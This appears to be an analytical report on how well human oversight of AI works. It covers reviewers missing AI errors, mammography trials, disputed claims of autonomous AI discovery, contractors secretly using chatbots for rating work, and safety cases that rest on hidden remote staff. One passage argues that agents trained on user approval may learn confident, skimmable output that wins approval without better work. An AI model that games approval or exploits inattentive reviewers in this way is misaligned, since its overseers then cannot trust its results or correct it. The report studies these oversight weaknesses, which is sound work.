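Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers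 checked only small samples of that work by hand.

The negative figure is the worrying one for oversight because, as models become better than people at more tasks, more reviewers will be in the position of the people checking hotel reviews. But the figures are averages over very different tasks, and they measure overall performance rather than errors caught. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop a few disastrous mistakes.

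### Mammography: better results with AI

Some of the best evidence that people and AI work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

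The AI gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, the highest risk. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

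This success is compatible with the failures in the experiments on wrong advice, because the trial measured cancers found, not AI errors caught. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time and a machine is right 95% of the time. If the doctors accept all its correct answers and catch and fix only a fifth of its errors, together they will be right 96% of the time. The doctors do much better than they did alone, even though they miss most of the machine's errors. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's performance.

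A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women and gives more detail about disagreements between radiologists and AI. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study wasn't randomized, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes it.

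In this system, radiologists first read a mammogram without seeing any AI warning. If they judged it unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists rejected about half of the alerts, so they were not simply approving them, but later follow-up of the women would be needed to establish how many of those rejections were right.

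The AI also tagged 154,891 mammograms as "normal" in the group screened with its help. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these (5%) for further discussion anyway, and 20 of them, or about one in 400, turned out to show cancer. They spent less time on tagged mammograms, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert. Even 16 seconds is far longer than the 1.2 seconds per case alleged at Cigna. Screening found 17.6% more cancers in the AI-supported group than in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the increase would still have been 16.7% if nobody had read the tagged images.

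### What separates good reviewers from poor ones

The rarity of errors can't fully explain why the coding testers did so badly. Breast cancer is also rare, at about six cases per 1,000 women in the German study, yet radiologists find most cases. Finding cancer is their whole task, whereas the testers were trying to program and the prompts interrupted them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognize them and whether the available interventions work. Screening radiologists do well on all three. They see the image as well as the AI's verdict, they could do the job without the AI, and they can call a woman back for more tests. The professionals in the hiring experiment could also reject any recommendation, but they had no agreed standard for when they should.

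The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI mistakes when a correction took extra work. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

### The irony of automation

Expertise helped reviewers catch machine errors in most of these experiments, but reviewing a machine's work may erode that expertise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this danger in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Once a machine handles the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, often in an unusual case that requires more skill than the routine ones.

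Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than its user can read them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They argue that the user also does less of the underlying work and gradually becomes less able to judge it.

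They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well, a tired user's approvals will reward plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident. Later versions may then become better at getting approval without getting better at the task.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and needs someone to follow its plan as it unfolds. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

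The argument that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which suggests that their attention faded and that a break might restore it. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same reviewers over months and compare them with colleagues who still do the work themselves.

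### Remedies

The best-known remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance, and the German mammography software has a version of it built in. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also made their own estimates first, and they still abandoned 38 correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Recording a judgment first also removes much of the saving from automation, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

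Giving reviewers fewer, more carefully chosen cases may be more practical. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers that the AI graded badly. The workshops collected participants' opinions of these approaches but did not measure how many errors each one caught.

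Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they partly did in the Swedish trial. This is a correlation across experiments, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways that explain the result.

Training modestly reduced bias in a University of Washington hiring experiment. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which a later section covers.

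Anthropic responded by handing routine approvals to software, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment gives little reason to trust the reviews of a person who has already approved 50 prompts that day, so this advice works best if the software leaves people only a few decisions.

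## Undisclosed human and AI work in AI laboratories' claims

When an AI laboratory announces that its model made a discovery alone, people may have contributed more than the announcement suggests. The reverse can happen when a laboratory pays people to judge its model's answers and some of them secretly have a chatbot do it.

### A discovery credited to 950 agents

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, called ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA. The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

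Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Anthropic's team gave agents one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. After 21.5 hours without human input, they had scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. The "950 agents" in press coverage were 949 sessions, which may not all have run at once.

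ART came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* points out that ordinary search software finds only the features its designers specified, so noticing an oddity has usually been a job for a human expert.

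Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the account. He told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding" (Recul, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026). He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

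Anthropic has said that its involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the company also said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

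Only human direction of the search itself would undermine the claim that the agents worked "autonomously". Mestre may well have found the pattern first, but two groups can find the same thing independently, so this doesn't show whether people guided the agents. If Claude had somehow learned the pattern from his drafts, the discovery would not have been new, but the agents would still have worked unattended, because Mestre's contribution would have come before the search, like any other training data.

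The evidence for such direction is circumstantial. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do good "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". But the project needed biologists for the laboratory tests anyway, so their authorship doesn't show that they steered the agents. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London accepted that an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgment about what mattered. Anthropic's announcement is a little confusing on this point, because the company credits its scientists with "only high-level direction" but also says it wants agents to collaborate with humans at every step of research.

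### Human choices outside the run

Even if the search ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention, people made choices before it started and after it ended, and some of those choices could account for much of its success.

Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, a promising place to look. Biotechnology already depends on these enzymes, and in bacteria they often occur with a partner protein and with RNA that doesn't code for protein. ART fits that description closely. A biologist who knew this could have written a brief telling the agents to look for partner genes and inspect the DNA on either side of each enzyme's gene. A vaguer brief would have left the agents to work that out. Either could fairly be called "one research brief", so the dispute with Mestre depends heavily on the brief's exact wording.

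A single prompt can contain a great deal of human expertise. In a related project, Anthropic had Claude design proteins that bind to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company supplied a prompt and then left the models to work autonomously. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives the prompt's length as about 16,000 words, or more than 30 pages. Although the models worked alone after receiving the prompt, a novice could not have written it.

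People also choose the data, and their choices don't always make the AI look better. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that the company included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not draw on successes recorded in its training data or online.

People can also help a model by choosing when to stop it. If they watch a run and end it when something interesting turns up, they are judging the results, even if they never type anything. A limit fixed in advance gives the model no help. For one set of protein designs, Anthropic set limits of 48 hours and 12,500 hours of computing on specialized chips.

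Selection among runs is the hardest choice for an outsider to see. If each run has a probability *q* of producing something striking, then the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 5%, a laboratory that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a result worth announcing. The successful run would be just as autonomous as if it had been the only one, but a reader who saw only that run would greatly overestimate how reliably the method works. People may also rewrite the brief after each failure, so that by the twentieth attempt it contains the lessons of the previous 19. Human guidance would then have built up between runs, even though nobody intervened during any of them. Constantin's figures for ART describe a single campaign and can't show whether others preceded it.

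Finally, someone has to select among the results. The agents filed 19 reports, and Anthropic built its announcement around one family of enzymes, ART. The agents deserve more of the credit if they had already ranked ART as the most interesting than if a biologist picked it out of the reports.

### Moltbook: how much did people direct?

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents only. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity, and many observers took this as a sign that machines were developing their own society.

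People could easily take part in Moltbook. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

Li estimated the human share from the timing of posts. Most agents on Moltbook ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any time. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean.

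| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The figures cover 9,838 authors with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of the agents in the data.

The cutoff for "autonomous" is strict. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). This falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts a quarter of the time would score about 0.87 and be classified as "unclear" even with no human involved. The true autonomous share could therefore be well above 15.3%.

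The upper cutoff makes more sense, because random skipping alone can't push the coefficient above 1 in this model. But an agent that posts every four hours, with one 48-hour interruption among 20 intervals, would have a coefficient of about 1.5. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study, so the 54.8% estimate depends on how the analysis treats that gap.

Li used the shutdown, which reset every agent's login, to check the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing. This shows that the owners of irregular agents were paying attention, which makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that they also prompted posts. Li's other signals, such as promotional language, had no significant association with timing. Li concludes that these signals capture other kinds of human influence, but the lack of association also means that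 they don't corroborate the classification.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) covered nearly the same days and reached a much lower estimate, that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree. It based this estimate on posting patterns and statements in profiles. The figure may be too low, because owners who wanted their agents to look independent had little reason to admit to steering them. The real share remains uncertain, and neither study had a set of agents whose human involvement was known.

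Li's finding about the posts that made Moltbook famous is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on an estimate for the whole site. None of the six viral phenomena Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four traced back to accounts that posted at irregular times, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

Timing also doesn't show whether an owner wrote instructions in advance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If the file instructs an agent to preach, the agent could do so every four hours for a month with no human labor at runtime, but its sermons would be poor evidence that machines invent religions.

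Some researchers have nevertheless treated Moltbook as a record of AI agents acting on their own. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes the literature as suggesting that the site offers an "objective, uninfluenced view" of autonomous systems. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), by contrast, acknowledges that nobody checked whether all the accounts were non-human, and limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

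### Human feedback that came from an AI

AI companies pay people to compare and criticize their models' answers, and use the results to train and test later versions. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in 404 Media that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several possible answers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

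Eight days later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for letting AI do this work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

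Other contractors check for AI use by looking for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and work finished suspiciously fast. According to an internal document, they must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. The document also bars them from explaining their suspicions, on the grounds that this would help people hide their AI use.

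These signs work best against careless users. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's critique in their own words and waits ten minutes before submitting it would probably go undetected. Ratings are even harder to check because selecting an answer produces no text to examine. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then selects it leaves little trace apart from the time taken.

Reviewers can also accuse the wrong person. Suppose AI wrote 10% of submissions, and reviewers flag 60% of those and 5% of the human-written ones. Only 57% of the flagged submissions would be AI-written, and 40% of the AI-written ones would go undetected. Contractors who never learn why they were suspected can't easily defend themselves. The number of dismissals is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often contractors submit AI-written work.

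Researchers have measured how often crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, use AI to do them. The oldest estimate comes from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognize AI-written summaries, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and done only months after ChatGPT's release.

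In a follow-up that year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues found that about 30% of workers used AI when they had received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to copy text cut the rate by about half. A ban like Mercor's may reduce AI use without ending it. But in both studies, crowd workers were writing summaries. Experts hired for their judgment might cheat less because they have better-paid work to lose, but they might also find today's chatbots more tempting.

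### When the human standard is partly AI

Many evaluations treat human ratings as the correct answer, so AI use among the raters can change their results. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI judge could replace its human raters. Let *h* be the judge's rate of agreement with real people, *m* its rate of agreement with raters who secretly use AI, and *a* the share of ratings that come from such raters. The laboratory will measure an agreement of

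(1 − *a*)*h* + *am*.

If an AI judge agrees with people 70% of the time and with other AIs 90% of the time, and 30% of the ratings it is compared with come from AI, the measured agreement is 76%. If earlier data without AI ratings showed that two people agree 75% of the time, the laboratory would conclude that its judge is as good as another person, when it is actually five points worse.

Chatbot ratings can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, but chatbots choose A only 35% of the time. If chatbots supply 30% of the ratings, A's score drops to 49% and B appears to win. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not correct the error, and would make the laboratory more confident in the wrong result.

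Careless human raters do a different kind of damage. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst. If 30% of the ratings in the same example were random, A would still win, but by less, with 53.5%. Laboratories often look for careless raters by checking how well raters agree. That check can fail when raters use AI. People who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, so their AI use may look like an improvement in quality.

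### The record that would settle a disputed claim

Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts to show how an agent noticed the repeats. Transcripts are good evidence of what happened during a run, but whether a discovery was autonomous also depends on what people did outside the run.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, configuration file and tool given to the agents | Whether people pointed them toward the result |
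| Human hours spent on the project, by task | How much expert work the result needed |
| A timed log of messages, restarts and stops by people | Whether the run was really unattended |
| All runs, including discarded ones, and the changes between them | How often the method works, and how much people learned from failures |

The count of human hours should include time spent writing and revising the brief for this particular search, reading the reports, and choosing among them. It should exclude time spent building general-purpose software, which, like training the model, would serve any project.

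For ART, the full brief would probably be the most informative item. If it never mentioned partner genes or neighboring DNA, there would be much less reason for Mestre's suspicion about human guidance. If it described in detail what to look for, "high-level direction" would be misleading. Mestre's dated drafts could separately establish who found the pattern first. If neither side wanted to publish, an independent biologist could compare the drafts with Anthropic's records in confidence.

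Anthropic could also give the same brief to the same model ten more times, with no access to anything published since September. This would be practical because the original search took less than a day. If most of the runs found ART, the original result was not a lucky pick from many attempts. Repeating the search with a shorter brief would show how much the instructions had contributed. Neither test could rule out that Claude had learned the pattern from Mestre's drafts, because every copy of the model would have learned it too. Ruling that out would require a search of the training data.

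## How hidden or nominal human work weakens a safety case

A safety case has a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is about how safe a system is and under what conditions. The evidence includes test results and operating records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company sells software that reads handwritten prescriptions and tells a pharmacy which drug and dose to supply. Its safety case might be very short:

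| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1% of prescriptions reach the pharmacy with an error |
| Argument | The software reads accurately, and next year's prescriptions will resemble last year's |
| Evidence | Last year, 99% of prescriptions reached the pharmacy without an error |

Hidden labor breaks the argument, which depends on the 99% being the software's alone. If staff in another office read the hardest prescriptions, that figure is true of the software and the staff together.

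Nominal review undermines a different version of the case. Suppose the company admits that its software makes too many mistakes, but says a pharmacist approves every reading. Its evidence is a log with an approval beside each prescription. The company's argument depends on the pharmacist catching mistakes, but the log shows only that someone clicked "approve".

### If the staff become unavailable

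Suppose the software sends 30% of prescriptions, the ones it finds hard to read, to the hidden staff. Alone, it would be 99% accurate on the easy prescriptions and 80% accurate on the hard ones. For the whole service to be 99% accurate, the staff must be 99% accurate too. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, the errors are:

| | Prescriptions | Errors with staff | Errors without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
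| Easy | 7,000 | 70 | 70 |
| Hard | 3,000 | 30 | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 670 (6.7%) |

If the staff become unavailable and the software answers everything, the error rate rises from 1% to 6.7%, although the software hasn't changed. Last year's record gives no warning of this, because the staff were there all year. If they can still handle a share *a* of the hard prescriptions, the error rate is

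6.7% − 5.7% × *a*.

Losing half of the staff's capacity would therefore nearly quadruple the errors, to 3.85%.

The company could instead hold the hard prescriptions until someone can read them. Only 1% of the finished prescriptions would then contain an error, but 3,000 patients out of 10,000 would be waiting for their medicine. Driverless cars work more like this, since they usually stop if they can't get an answer they need. A safety case that counts only errors would miss the harm caused by delays.

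A regulator who knew about the staff would know what else to check, such as how many people are on duty and what happens if they don't answer, although disclosing the staff wouldn't make the service safer.

### If the reviewer catches too little

Now suppose the company drops the hidden staff and has a pharmacist check every reading. The software errs 6.7% of the time, so the pharmacist must catch at least 85% of its errors to keep the total error rate at 1%. If the pharmacist caught 20% of them, about 5.4% of prescriptions would still be wrong. Few of the reviewers in the experiments described earlier came close to 85%.

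Hidden workers do real work, so the system becomes dangerous when they leave. Losing a nominal reviewer changes almost nothing, because errors were already getting through.

### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards, such as software and a human reviewer, gives their combined failure rate only if the reviewer does no worse on the cases where the software tends to fail. Under that condition, if the software errs in 6.7% of cases and the reviewer misses 18.5% of errors, the combined rate is 1.2%.

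Bad handwriting is hard for pharmacists too. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of errors in easy prescriptions and 50% in hard ones, which averages 18.5% over all prescriptions. Most of the software's errors are in the hard ones, where the reviewer is weakest:

| | Share of cases | Software errs | Reviewer misses | Errors remaining, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 1% | 5% | 0.035% |
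| Hard | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% |

The true error rate is about 3%, two and a half times the product. In general, let *m* be the software's error rate on a given kind of case and *r* the reviewer's miss rate on it. The share of errors that get past both is

mean(*m*) × mean(*r*) + Cov(*m*, *r*).

The covariance, Cov(*m*, *r*), measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Here it is 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the product.

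A company could arrive at the misleading 18.5% honestly, by planting errors at random among all its prescriptions and counting how many the reviewer missed. If it planted them where the software makes mistakes, it would find that the reviewer misses 45%.

Two safeguards can also fail together because a single event disables both.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went dark on major streets. Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic.

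Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A power outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to traffic congestion.

Waymo's account shows that dependence on remote staff contributed to the gridlock, but not how much. The company gave no figures for requests, agents on duty or stopped cars, and it mainly blamed the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed, and he called the event an "operational management failure".

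A rough calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their total. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, agents would have spent about 58 hours on them. About 70 agents, the number Waymo had on duty two months later, could have done that work in 50 minutes. But if 700 requests had arrived at the same moment, the last would have taken five minutes to answer. The calculation leaves out requests from cars that never got across and the agents' work for other cities.

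A car that waits five minutes at an intersection also holds up the traffic behind it. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school center that studies technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars must move before others can.

Failed cellular networks may have been a second cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked them out too, which Waymo did not mention. If some requests or answers never arrived, more agents would not have helped those cars. The power failure would then have increased the need for remote help and also blocked some of it. Multiplying the usual chance that a car needs help by the usual chance that help is unavailable would have greatly underestimated the risk of both happening at once.

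The surge weakened another safeguard, the hotline for first responders. Waymo told city supervisors at a later hearing that it had delayed answers on the hotline, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo was slowest to answer when its cars were stuck and emergency crews most needed to reach it. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires.

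The 7,000 crossings were a success for the service, as Waymo presented them. But they can't show how well the software handles dark intersections alone, because Waymo didn't report how many crossings a human agent had confirmed.

That gap matters because Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. This should shorten the backlog in the next outage, but it also removes a human check. Little is lost if agents had nearly always agreed with the car, but if they had often corrected it, some cars may now make mistakes that agents used to prevent. Waymo could show which is true by publishing how often its agents disagreed with the car.

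### Changes that make old evidence inapplicable

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and said they had worked in smaller outages. After December, it began refining them "to match our current scale". The earlier outages were good evidence about a smaller fleet, but that evidence no longer applied once the fleet had grown.

Other changes can have the same effect. In the prescription service, each change below would break the 1% claim, assuming that the software answers whatever the staff can't:

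| Change | Example | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Prescriptions double, but the staff's capacity stays the same | 3.85% |
| Fewer staff | A third of the staff leave | 2.9% |
| New contractor | The new staff get 5% of hard prescriptions wrong instead of 1% | 2.2% |
| Slower connection | A tenth of the staff's answers arrive too late to use | 1.6% |

None of these changes touches the software. A company that repeats its safety tests only after software updates would miss all four.

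The company can avoid rebuilding its safety case every time someone resigns by writing the limits into the claim, for example "at most 1% errors, with up to 10,000 prescriptions a day and at least 20 trained staff on duty". Robotaxi companies already limit their claims to certain weather, roads and times of day. Treating staffing as another operating condition would make it obvious when the evidence no longer applies.

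### What California now requires

Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had been working on new rules since 2024 and adopted them on April 28, 2026.

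The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, requires a safety case to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which covers commercial deployment, requires companies to describe such a case when they apply for a permit.

For cars without a driver, the description must cover remote staff. The company has to explain:

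- what triggers a request for help, and how quickly staff respond
- what the staff can see, such as camera images and the car's speed
- the average and maximum delay in the connection, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with it
- how it trains the staff

Other provisions require the company to explain how it assigns requests, how it decides how many agents it needs, and what the car does if the connection fails. Aurora and Tesla gave no delay figures to Senator Markey's investigation, but either company would have to give them to the DMV to get a driverless permit in California.

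These are sensible questions, and a good answer about staffing might have exposed Waymo's problem before December. But the list includes no question about how often cars need help or how often the staff's answers are wrong. A company whose agents misjudged one school bus in twenty could describe their training in detail without disclosing that error rate.

The DMV also set no maximum time for responding to a car's request. From July 2026, however, companies applying for permits for ordinary-sized driverless cars must certify that staff will answer the hotline for emergency crews within 30 seconds. This addresses the hotline delays in San Francisco, but not the backlog of requests from the cars.

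Companies have to describe their evidence but don't have to submit all of it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". This is reasonable for engineering files, but the DMV may then see a company's summary of its response times without the log used to produce it. The department can bring in outside experts to review a safety case.

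The rules for updating a safety case are weaker. A company with a deployment permit must file an amended application, with an updated safety case, before it moves into a new area, adds a type of road or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. The list doesn't include changes in fleet size, the number of remote staff or connection speed. For changes to its remote assistants, the company only has to notify the DMV in writing within ten business days. Deployment permits don't expire, so a company may be able to double its fleet in the same city without filing a new safety case.

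California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the testing rules, included one way to close this gap. It required companies to report any material change to the main elements of their safety case within ten business days.

The DMV does have better ways to respond once a problem appears. It could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Now it can also order a company to run fewer cars, shorten its hours or leave part of a city. Any of these would help a company whose fleet had outgrown its staff.

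### What the new reports count

California used to require companies testing autonomous cars to report "disengagements", occasions when the self-driving system failed or when safety required a person to take over. Companies with deployment permits didn't have to file these reports. The DMV dropped the requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and, in its view, "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The criticism is reasonable, since a company could improve its numbers by telling test drivers to be less careful.

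Two new reports partly replace them. An immobilization report covers a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A system-failure report covers a malfunction after which a person in the driver's seat takes over. A robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat therefore never requires a system-failure report, however often it needs advice.

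| Event | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A driverless car gets advice and drives on | No |
| A driverless car waits ten minutes in a lane for advice, then drives on | No |
| Advice fails, and an employee comes to drive the car away | Yes, as an immobilization |
| A test driver takes over after a malfunction | Yes, as a system failure |
| A test driver takes over as a precaution | No |

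The answers about advice follow from the DMV's definition of an immobilization, but the reporting requirements are less clear. They list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way a company may have cleared a stopped car, so companies may differ on whether to report cars that needed only advice.

The State Assembly's paper uses the San Francisco outage as an example of immobilization but also notes that the Waymo cars ultimately completed their trips. Under the DMV's definition, a car that waited for a confirmation and then drove on would not count as immobilized.

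Routine remote assistance therefore remains uncounted under the DMV's rules. An immobilization report must state whether remote staff tried to move the car, so the reports will record only their failures. The old reports didn't count advice either, so the DMV has not removed any information about it. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026) points out that the rules also leave in place the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis.

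The best argument against counting requests is that companies might make their cars request help less often, even when requesting it would be safer. The DMV could reduce this incentive by also collecting waiting times and the share of answers that changed the car's plan. A company that cut its requests by letting cars proceed without needed help would probably have more immobilizations or crashes, which it already has to report.

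### Human approval of AI agents

AI developers rely on a similar argument when they present user approval as a safeguard on an agent's actions. It is easy to show that an agent asks for permission, harder to show that it asks before the actions that matter, and harder still to show that users refuse the bad ones. Without evidence that users refuse bad actions, a safety case can't count approval as protection.

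Anthropic has published such evidence for Claude Code, and it is discouraging: in the test described earlier, people approved most of the dangerous commands.

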